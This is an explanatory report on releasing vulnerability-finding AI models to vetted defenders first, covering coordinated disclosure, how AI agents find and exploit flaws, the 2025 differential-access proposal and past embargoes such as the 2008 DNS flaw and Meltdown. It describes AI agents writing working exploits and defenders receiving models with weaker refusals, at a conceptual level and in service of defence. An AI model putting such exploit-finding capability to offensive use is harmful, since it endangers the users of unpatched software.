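# Giving cyber defenders the most capable AI first: staged release of vulnerability-finding models

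## What it means to release a cyber-capable AI model to defenders first

A defender-first release is a way of launching an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The developer first gives the model to selected organisations that write, maintain or protect important software, such as software companies, open-source volunteers, operators of power grids and banks, and government cyber agencies. Other customers get it later, get a modified version, or never get it. The aim is to let the chosen organisations find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable tool.

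Most examples date from 2026. The best known is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic offered only to a limited group from April of that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company limited access because AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and other developers would soon have similar models. How much a few months' lead could help a defender depends on what happens to a flaw between its discovery and its repair.

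### From a flaw to an installed fix

Calread, an invented example, is a small open-source library, meaning reusable code that anyone may copy. Two volunteers maintain it, and email programs use it to open calendar invitations. Each invitation includes a number giving the length of its title. Calread sets aside memory for 256 characters, then copies that number of characters without checking that they fit. Ordinary titles fit, but a title of 4,000 characters overruns the space and overwrites neighbouring memory, including data that determine which instruction the program runs next.

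The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that makes use of a vulnerability. In this example, it would be an invitation built to take over the recipient's email program. A file that only crashes the program is enough to prove that the flaw is real, and researchers call such a demonstration a proof of concept. Until the two volunteers learn of the missing check, they cannot fix it, and the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

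Suppose an honest researcher finds the flaw first. The steps below follow the ideal sequence in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) from CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated such cases since 1988. The days are made up, except for one interval.

| Day | What happens | Who knows of the flaw | Which copies are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher spots the missing check and builds a file that crashes Calread | The researcher | None |
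| 1 | The researcher writes privately to the maintainers, enclosing the file | The maintainers too | None |
| 4 | The maintainers reproduce the crash, judge it serious and agree to publish on day 60 | No one new | None |
| 20 | They write a patch, one line that rejects overlong titles, and the researcher tests it | No one new | None |
| 45 | They send the patch privately to a company whose email program contains Calread | The company too | None |
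| 60 | The patch and a public warning appear together | Everyone | Those that update at once |
| 103 | A hospital installs the update on its mail system | Everyone | The hospital's too |

This is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's developer privately and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period of agreed secrecy, here from day 1 to day 60, is called an embargo.

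CERT/CC distinguishes between a product and an instance, which is one installed copy of it. On day 60 the maintainers have repaired the product, but the hospital's instance stays vulnerable for another 43 days. The 43 days in this example is the actual median time that organisations took to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 days a year earlier. The figures come from the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, as reported in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before.

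### How an AI agent hunts for flaws

Day 0 work used to require a specialist, often helped by a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and detects crashes. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and react to the results, now does much of it alone. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet connection, then gave Claude Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability.

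The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to hold an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles logins or interprets data from the internet gets a 5, as Calread's title-reading code would. Separate copies of the agent then took different files so that they would not all report the same flaw. Each copy read its file and formed a hypothesis, for example that nothing limits the length of the title. It tested the hypothesis by running the program, adding debugging code where that helped, and trying again when the result did not fit. It then either stated that the file held no flaw or wrote a report with a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Another agent read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth attention. People checked the most severe cases before a report went to a maintainer.

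The confirmation is more reliable for some kinds of flaw than for others. It is close to certain for memory errors like Calread's, because a standard tool halts the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. A login page that lets someone in without a password does not crash, so to recognise the flaw the agent has to work out what the code was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues say they could not validate such findings nearly as well.

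Rating severity also takes judgement, but models apparently do it well. Human experts who reviewed 198 reports gave exactly the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The surest way to test severity is to write the exploit. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed one flaw after reading the code, because a common protection should have blocked any attack, but the model's working exploit showed that the protection did not apply.

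OpenAI opened its version of the loop to paying customers in March 2026. *Codex Security now in research preview* explains that the agent starts a step earlier by writing a threat model, a description of what the system does, what it trusts and where outsiders can reach it. Users can correct this description. The agent ranks its findings by the harm they could do in that system, then proposes a patch.

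A draft patch needs its own checks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists the usual ones: run the project's existing tests, check formal properties of the code, and rerun the proof of concept. For Calread, the overlong invitation must fail harmlessly and ordinary invitations must still open. PatchAgent, one system in the survey, repaired more than 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities in this way.

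None of this guarantees useful reports. Open-source maintainers told OpenAI that they received plenty of vulnerability reports and that far too many were poor. A volunteer can spend an evening checking a false report that took the agent's operator very little effort to produce.

Attempts to automate both finding and patching software flaws go back at least a decade. In August 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven autonomous systems spent almost ten hours patching flaws in unfamiliar software while looking for weaknesses in their rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won (DARPA, 2016). DARPA's follow-up competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used language models on real open-source projects. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK* that a patch earned up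 to six points, while only demonstrating a flaw earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists' systems to become open source, which made them available to both defenders and attackers.

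### Where the attacker's task and the defender's task part

An attacker and a defender want the same thing from the agent until it has confirmed a flaw. An exploit is also useful to both, since a defender with a thousand reports has to know which ones matter. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues write that general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently made it better at both patching and exploiting. It wrote exploits routinely, although earlier evidence had suggested that agents might help defenders more than attackers. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* cites BountyBench, a benchmark on which leading agents were notably stronger at patching than at exploitation, and Anthropic had said much the same of its previous model a month before Mythos Preview arrived.

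Once a flaw is confirmed, the attacker and the defender have different jobs. The attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the defender has to find them all, fix them and get the fixes installed. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises, Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded from this in 2019 that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little and the defender when both invest a lot. This is because an unchanging program contains a finite number of flaws.

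Better tools for both attackers and defenders can make things much worse before they make them better, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))²⁰. That is about 18% when *p* is 1% and 85% when *p* is 10%. At 50%, the attacker is almost sure to succeed. The attacker's chance then falls to 18% when both sides find 99% of the flaws, and to 2% when they find 99.9%. The calculation is crude. It assumes the two sides find flaws independently, but two parties using the same model will tend to find the same ones, which helps the defender. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, and ignores the new flaws that arrive as software changes.

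Attackers and defenders both have advantages, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for each side. One argument for the defender is that a single flaw is often only the first step in an attack. An intruder may still have to pass a firewall, install software without setting off an antivirus program and carry data out unnoticed, and a mistake at any stage can give the attack away. One argument for the attacker is that defence has to be reliable. A patch that breaks a hospital's email one time in ten isn't worth installing, while an exploit that fails nine times in ten may still be useful to an attacker.

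The defender's extra work does the most harm at the installation stage, because publishing a patch also informs attackers. Anyone can compare the old Calread with the new one, see the added line and infer what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues gave their model the public identifiers of old, already patched flaws in Linux and got working exploits, one of them in under a day for less than $2,000. A skilled person used to need days or weeks for each. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that organisations may now have only hours between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers, far less than the 43 days above, in a month when Microsoft alone released more than 600 fixes. The gap was already doing damage before the newest models. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), using data from 2025,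 reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, more than with stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

So a model that finds flaws early buys safety only to the extent that someone uses the time to write patches and install them.

### The parts of a defender-first release

The developer begins by choosing who gets the model first. A larger group can examine more software, but each additional member makes it more likely that access or findings will leak. CERT/CC likewise observes that embargoes are more likely to leak the more parties they include and the longer they last.

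Members accept conditions of use, which may limit them to testing their own systems and the open-source software they depend on. The conditions may also set who pays and what members must share with one another. They partly replace safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with attacks. A filter that blocks public requests for exploits also blocks requests from defenders trying to confirm a flaw, so approved users often get a version that refuses fewer requests. Anthropic, for instance, offers verified security professionals its models with weaker blocking.

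The restricted period is the time during which only selected parties may use the model. The developer needs some way to end it, such as setting a date, waiting until its safeguards are good enough for general release, widening the group step by step, or keeping the model restricted and releasing a different one. The restricted period differs from the head start, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one from any source. The developer decides how long its own restrictions last, but it can't control the length of the head start, which ends as soon as attackers steal access or a rival releases an equally capable model.

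All of this assumes a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can then turn customers away, refuse requests, keep logs and cut off accounts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* cautions that such supervision may become impractical with enough users and requests, and that a customer who is refused can look for a less scrupulous provider. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model privately and modify it, including by training the refusals away, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer could still let defenders test an open-weight model before publishing it, but publication would permanently end the restricted period.

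### Holding back a model and holding back its findings

A developer with a strong flaw-finding model can decide separately whether to release the model and whether to publish the flaws the model has already found. It could release the model to everyone while withholding the flaws it found in testing, though any customer might then find them again. It could also restrict the model and publish every flaw at once, which would give attackers flaws to exploit even without access to the model.

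In April 2026, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview and reported the unpatched flaws privately to the people responsible for the software. For some of these flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a document but reveals nothing practical about its contents. Once the document is published, anyone can recompute the string and check that Anthropic had that exact text in April. The hash does not show that the text describes a real flaw, so readers have to take that claim on trust until the document is published.

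Secrecy about a finding is temporary. Once the Calread patch is out, there is little left to protect, and if no patch comes, a deadline ends the secrecy. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish the documents behind their hashes no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. If a finding leaks early, it harms the users of one product. But a stranger who gains access to the model can look for flaws in any product, including flaws the model's developer never looked for, and no patch can prevent that. Restricting a model also has no customary deadline, so the developer or a government has to decide when the restriction is no longer justified.

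## The argument for a head start, and the 2025 proposal for differential access

Giving defenders a capability first is one version of an older idea, that people who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to change what arrives before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology that is feasible and profitable, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom wanted them to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons, because it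 is very hard to stop a technology spreading further once many parties have it.

A model that finds software flaws is hard to place in this scheme because it helps both attack and defence. Bostrom wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case they help by widening those countries' lead over potential enemies. The argument for defender-first release rests on much the same exception, with vetted organisations in place of responsible countries. It also has the same problem, which is that somebody has to decide who is responsible.

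*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for people who fund and regulate research. Its original version proposed "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing", which may mean delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing safety, defensive or substitute technologies. A later chapter by Sandberg, one of the co-authors, has the same title and explains these terms. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture modifies a coal plant. A defensive technology reduces the harm without modifying the source, and a substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar power does. For a flaw-finding model, a filter that blocks requests for exploits would be a safety technology, and a patch would be a defensive one.

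The approach only works if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can also change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues thought both were sometimes possible, but in a December 2023 revision they stopped calling the approach a principle and described it as only one lens for generating options that then need wider scrutiny. Sandberg adds that it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Language models are an extreme case. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with better coding, so Anthropic could hardly have delayed one and hurried the other, though it could still choose who got the model.

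Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political condition in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, also promotes technologies that favour defence and discourages those that favour attack, but without giving more power to a central authority. It emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing down offence, as *Beyond Defensive Technology* notes, whereas Bostrom emphasised both. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin described the aim as technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A developer that gives its best model to companies it has chosen makes a very similar assumption.

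The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that if extremely capable AI is only a few years away, there isn't enough time to build good defences without also slowing the dangerous work. His reply included a possible last resort, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. On this view, a year of emergency effort can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. By the same reasoning, a head start of a few months is worth much more if defenders drop other work to use it.

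OpenAI had already released a language model in stages in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive material in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Some AI and security researchers got the larger versions early so that they could study misuse and ways of detecting generated text, which resembles the later programmes. But these researchers had no list of flaws to repair, and no software patch could stop readers from believing fake articles. OpenAI also published each version to everyone at once, and it could not recall the weights afterwards. A defender-first release stages access by user instead of by model size, and gives the early users flaws to repair.

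### How *Asymmetry by Design* sorts models and defenders

*Asymmetry by Design*, published in 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposed a method for dividing users called differential access. Under this method, access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities is deliberately shaped to give defenders an advantage. The institute objected that developers often decided on access by looking at the harm a capability could do, without asking which important defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may steal a model, adapt an open one or build their own, and then face defenders who have never had anything similar. The institute calls this an "offensive overhang". IAPS's companion memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, warns that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders do.

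The method offers three approaches, which shade into one another.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk ones, including those that open models already match | Potentially everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use them too, with little oversight |
| Manage access | Medium- and higher-risk ones | Vetted users, in tiers with different limits | Vetting and monitoring are slow and complicated |
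| Deny by default | The highest-risk ones, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A select few, or in the extreme only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

To choose between the approaches, a developer would ideally estimate how much damage the model could do in the world, but that is very hard, so the institute uses skill as a proxy. It suggests a scale from the UK AI Security Institute that runs from no cyber skill (0) through apprentice (2), practitioner (3) and expert (4) to the abilities of a well-resourced state (6). A model's highest score in any area sets its level, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, while outsiders can raise it at little expense by connecting the model to better tools. The proposal sets no exact level for switching from one approach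 to the next, and a developer can mix them.

The proxy score doesn't account for what attackers already have. Withholding a level 4 model does little good if anyone can download another level 4 model. The institute partly addresses this by suggesting that developers promote access once open models have caught up.

Managed access allows finer distinctions among users. In the institute's example, a major operating-system developer might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A vetted researcher could ask it for a proof of concept but not for a detailed plan to attack a named target. Other users would get a version with safeguards against both.

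The institute then rates defenders on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much of society or the digital world depends on an organisation. Maturity is how well the organisation protects itself and how readily it can adopt new AI tools. Keystone defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft, the large cloud companies and national cyber agencies, score high on both. Low-maturity critical actors, such as many power and water operators, matter just as much but have little capacity to use the tools. Their control equipment may be decades old and cut off from outside networks. They may also operate under strict rules and have no staff who know AI. The institute would therefore often give the model to their equipment suppliers and security contractors.

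Lower-criticality force multipliers are independent researchers, universities and others who find flaws in widely used software. They are skilled, but their number makes them hard to supervise. The institute expects them to be among the first to lose access if a model's capability or misuse rises sharply.

The proposal includes four worked examples. One, an accelerator for infrastructure security, would promote access among start-ups and established suppliers, with governments providing test sites. Another, an authorisation scheme for researchers, would block exploit requests from most users but allow them from people who had proved their identity and accepted closer logging. In the most restrictive example, the owner would keep the model to itself and offer a service, such as simulating an attack by a foreign state. This would protect the model, but clients would have to let the owner into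 sensitive systems, and if a government ran the service, they might worry that it would keep the flaws it found for its own use.

The remaining scheme, a rapid response force, is the closest to what Anthropic set up in 2026. A developer brings together a small group of keystone defenders, perhaps with governments and bodies such as the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Members use the model to look for intruders in their own systems and to find flaws in their software before releasing it, so that users never need to patch them. They would need a way to cooperate without revealing secrets to competitors. Governments might have to protect them from antitrust claims, but narrowly enough to avoid unduly favouring established companies. The developer might also remove unrelated dangerous skills from the model, for example in biology, in case a member's employee was malicious.

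### What has to be true for a head start to work

*Asymmetry by Design* describes how to run such schemes in far more detail than it defends the assumption that a head start helps. That assumption depends on four premises:

1. Defenders can use the capability.
2. Software has few enough flaws that fixing some leaves attackers noticeably worse off.
3. Fixes reach users in time.
4. Attackers lack an equal tool in the meantime.

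All four bear on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack something compared with protecting it. Researchers have not settled whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall, but the case for a head start does not need a general answer. A head start is most useful if better tools favour attackers at first and defenders later, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 argument about investment suggests, because defenders can then get through the early period before attackers have the tools. If attackers keep the advantage, a head start mostly postpones the harm.

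In the earlier toy program with 20 flaws, the lasting benefit of a head start depends on how thoroughly defenders use it. If attackers find any given flaw with probability *a* and defenders find and fix it with probability *d*, independently, the attackers get in with probability 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))²⁰. With both sides at 10%, that is 85%. If a new model raises defenders to 90% while attackers stay at 10%, the chance falls to 18%. Once attackers get the same model and also reach 90%, it returns to 85%, so the head start has reduced the risk only temporarily. If defenders had used the time to reach 99%, attackers at 90% would have about a 17% chance of getting in, and if defenders had reached 99.9%, about 2%.

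Large technology companies can probably meet the first premise, since they have the staff and a strong commercial reason to protect their products. The premise is much less certain for other organisations. In a 2026 Lawfare article, researchers who had proposed differential access complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for using access to strengthen defences where organisations need it most. A follow-up, IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, observes that federal agencies and infrastructure operators appear less involved in the companies' programmes. It adds that developers make these choices without a full view of the threats, some of which only governments with classified intelligence can see.

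Finding flaws in code may also be the wrong help for some defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* reviews five cases of attacks on critical infrastructure. In three of them the attackers exploited no major software vulnerability, and in the other two, including the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, poor configuration was still the larger problem. Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company attacked in 2021, had a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity. An AI agent might have caught this, but only if it checked settings and not just source code.

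Whether flaws are finite enough depends partly on how dense they are. Suppose defenders fix 15 flaws at random in a program that has 20. An attacker who then finds one of the original 20 at random has a 75% chance of finding one that is already fixed. If the program has 2,000 flaws, the chance is below 1%. In practice, similar models find some of the same flaws, so a defender's first fixes should be worth more than these figures imply, even in a very large program. New code also keeps adding flaws for the model to find, which is the best reason for the rapid response force to search code before release.

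The third premise is the weakest. A cloud company can repair its own servers, and many phones update themselves overnight, but Verizon's median time for full patching is 43 days, while attackers may need only hours. In the toy calculation, if defenders have found all 20 flaws but a computer has only half the fixes, an attacker who finds 90% of the flaws is almost certain to get in. Changed settings or network blocks can sometimes protect a machine until someone installs the patch, and defenders could also prepare those during a restricted period.

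How long attackers will lack an equal tool has to be measured, but past attempts to restrict technologies suggest when a head start is plausible. Sandberg reviews such attempts and finds that they tend to work when the necessary infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, and to fail when the technology is cheap, portable and in demand. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption and largely failed because computer code is portable. A frontier AI model has features of both kinds of technology, because training it takes enormous computing facilities but the finished model is a set of files that someone can copy. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that this makes organisations with early access attractive targets for thieves.

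### The main objections

One objection is that flaws will be found faster than they can be fixed. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that if defenders keep working mainly at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than legitimate users can develop and deploy patches. Giving defenders a better search tool first does not speed up patching and may add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. The usual reply is to automate the later steps too, and to judge programmes by flaws fixed instead of flaws found. Also, a flaw that a defender has found but not yet fixed leaves users no worse off than one nobody has found, provided the finding stays secret. The objection is therefore a reason to expect less benefit from a head start, but it does not show that a head start does harm, although secrecy gets harder to maintain as the backlog grows.

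Delay also affects defenders outside the early-access group. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, argues that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. Security companies have an interest in getting these models, but *Asymmetry by Design* also acknowledges this risk. It proposes favouring defenders whose work protects others, because a hospital can benefit from a Windows patch without having access to the model.

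That answer covers shared products but leaves out a lot of other software. *The dual use gap*, a 2026 forum post, points to abandoned packages, poorly integrated online services and small teams, and argues that attackers can go after weak targets in bulk while defence has to work in each particular setting. An abandoned package has no maintainer to write a patch, and Microsoft's repairs to Windows don't fix a regional bank's custom payment system. While attackers also lack the tool, the bank misses a chance to improve but faces no new danger. The serious harm starts when attackers get an equally capable tool and the bank is still waiting for access, so a developer has good reason to end the restricted period by then.

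The objection to concentrated access is harder to answer. Buterin wrote in *My techno-optimism* that "far too many plans to save the world" give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope the group uses it wisely. In cybersecurity, such a group can see flaws in software that billions of people use, and nothing forces it to report them all. The US National Security Agency exploited a Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue from at least 2012, and the flaw became public and received a fix only in 2017. Monitoring the group's use of the model helps, but it also gives the developer detailed information about its customers' weaknesses. The developer may also be vetting its own competitors, so the institute suggests that an independent body could run admissions.

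Defenders give up some power whenever they patch a flaw, since they can no longer exploit it in updated systems. That makes this case different from most of the concentrations of power that worry Buterin, but only for flaws they choose to report. Buterin suggests a different incentive, which is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over while causing a catastrophe. All owners would then have reason to secure their systems, and nobody would have to choose the trusted few. The cost could fall heavily on operators like the water utilities, which are least able to find or fix their own flaws.

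A time limit would at least keep the period of privileged access short. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that developers could agree to routinely give major software companies 90 days to search their own systems with a new tool. It offers coordinated disclosure as a possible model, in which those keeping a vulnerability secret have long faced a deadline.

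## Embargoes before AI: the 2008 DNS flaw, Meltdown and Spectre, and Microsoft's partner programme

Long before AI models could find software flaws, companies were telling small groups about flaws that were still secret. The organisers of these embargoes faced many of the same questions as a developer restricting a model today, including whom to tell, how long to wait and what to do when the secret gets out.

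### The 2008 DNS flaw

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An internet provider's name server looks up an address, stores the answer for a set time and gives the stored copy to anyone who asks. In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a US security researcher, found a fast way to make these servers store false answers. An attacker could use it to send everyone who relied on an affected server to a site of the attacker's choosing.

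Each lookup carried a random number, one of about 65,000, and the server accepted only a reply with the same number. An attacker could try to guess the number by sending forged replies, but the server would soon receive the real answer and store it, perhaps for days. Kaminsky got around this by asking for names that did not exist, such as 1.google.com, then 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these names, so each request allowed a new round of guesses, and a successful forgery could also supply a false address for Google itself. Test attacks took as little as 10 seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

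The weakness was in the design of DNS, so many vendors had to repair their products. On 31 March, 16 experts and vendors met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington. Many of them arrived without knowing why, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*. They agreed to make servers send each lookup from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel that a forger would also have to guess. By the figures in Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, this raised the number of combinations from 2¹⁶ to about 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. The patch also partly hid the flaw, because it didn't show that an attack involved asking for invented names.

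CERT/CC, the coordination centre where Faber worked, then contacted roughly 150 vendors. It first asked which of them had written their own DNS software, without giving any details, and sent the technical explanation and timetable in a second message. The vendors all had to release their patches on the same day, because the first patch would otherwise have exposed the other vendors' products. Claburn (2008) reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* that more than 80 vendors took part in the campaign that began on 8 July.

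Kaminsky had also promised to explain the flaw on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most popular DNS software, said it had been good "to light the fuse" before showing people the dynamite. He thought the approaching talk helped keep the vendors on schedule.

| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Vendors publish their patches, and Kaminsky asks researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days |
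| 9 July | Kaminsky briefs a handful of sceptical researchers in confidence |
| About 10 July | Pieter de Boer, another researcher, finds the flaw independently, 51 hours after the announcement |
| 21 July | The researcher Halvar Flake publishes a guess, and the security company Matasano posts a confirmation with details |
| 23 July | Attack code appears in Metasploit, a public tool for testing security |
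| 30 July | CERT/CC has confirmation of real attacks |
| 6 August | Kaminsky gives the talk |

The vendors had kept the secret for 14 weeks, but Matasano's post came only 12 days after Kaminsky briefed sceptics, including the company's Thomas Ptacek, on 9 July. He had briefed them because secrecy was making the patch harder to promote. Administrators were reluctant to change such important servers without knowing why, and the patch did not work properly with some corporate firewalls.

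The patches still spread fairly quickly. Among name servers that ran a self-test on Kaminsky's site, 85% were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July and just over half on 25 July. Faber measured traffic from another group of servers and found about a quarter still vulnerable after a month. He concluded that the long private phase had added minimal risk and that the planned 30 days between patch and explanation would have been enough. That conclusion is generous given how many servers remained exposed, and Faber's own employer had coordinated the process. The leak brought attacks before patching had finished, though Kaminsky still preferred having 13 days to patch to having none.

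### Meltdown and Spectre

In June 2017 Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, told the chip designers Intel, AMD and ARM about weaknesses in their processors that could let a malicious program read sensitive data from a computer's memory. This was especially worrying for cloud companies, because different customers' programs often run on the same machine. University and company researchers also found the weaknesses independently. The two main flaws became known as Meltdown and Spectre.

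Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days, which would have run out by the end of September. After consulting the affected companies, it extended the deadline to 9 January 2018, more than six months after the first warning, because the repairs were so complicated, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. The companies had to bring publication forward to 3 January because outsiders noticed, without a leak from any insider, that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a critical processor flaw.

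Intel told only a small group of customers in advance. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business, names Microsoft, Amazon, ARM and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba among them. The US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news on 3 January, and the National Security Agency hadn't known either. CERT/CC had helped run the DNS embargo and people from the US government had attended the Redmond meeting, but nobody told CERT/CC or the government about Meltdown and Spectre before publication. Digital Trends reports that Intel said it had planned to brief the government before 9 January, though even that plan would have given the government less than a week's notice.

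Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, thought it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew about Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because it routinely monitors such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared information with the authorities "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a non-disclosure agreement had protected Intel's information. Researchers saw no evidence of misuse, though an intelligence agency that had used the information quietly might not have left any.

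The harm to smaller cloud companies is easier to see. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce almost at once that their cloud customers were largely protected. On 19 January DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, was still testing a fix. "Other folks had a six-month head start," said Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, another cloud company. Homeland Security's emergency response team also struggled, first linking to an advisory claiming that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws, and later telling people to install patches instead.

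Makers of smaller operating systems shared a private mailing list for early warnings, linux-distros, but it was of little use for flaws like these. Its founder, Solar Designer, wrote in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (2023) that almost none of the processor flaws handled since mid-2017 had come to the list. Solar Designer was glad, because the list's 14-day limit might have been too short for such complicated repairs, and makers of proprietary systems would have objected to Linux publishing first.

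In early 2018 the US House Energy and Commerce Committee asked seven companies to justify the embargo on Meltdown and Spectre. They replied that they had followed standard industry practice. Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, thought it made sense to warn only a few large global firms, since every extra recipient was another possible leak. Neither argument explains why Lenovo and Alibaba learned of the flaws before Homeland Security did.

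### Microsoft's standing club

The DNS and processor embargoes each needed a new group of insiders, but Microsoft has a permanent one, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), whose members are security software companies around the world. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) explains that members receive early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can update their own protections. An antivirus program that recognises an attack can protect a computer whose owner hasn't yet installed the patch.

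Members sign a non-disclosure agreement and typically get the details two weeks before Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly day for security updates, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. Microsoft has also given members proof-of-concept code, which a security company can use to test whether its product catches the attack. However, an attacker who obtained the code would already have much of an exploit.

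In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPtech, from its partner programme, MAPP, for breaking the non-disclosure agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. Suspicion of a leak returned in July 2025, when intruders broke into servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel had demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin that May and disclosed it responsibly for a $100,000 prize. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP members had received the details. Microsoft released a patch on 8 July, but attackers found a way around it and the company had to issue a stronger one, according to ProPublica.

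The attackers can't have learned of the flaw from the patch, because the probing began a day before it came out. The dates would fit a leak from a member, a leak from somewhere else in the two months since the contest, or an independent discovery. Microsoft linked many of the attacks to two Chinese groups, which is consistent with a leak in China but doesn't show how the groups learned of the flaw.

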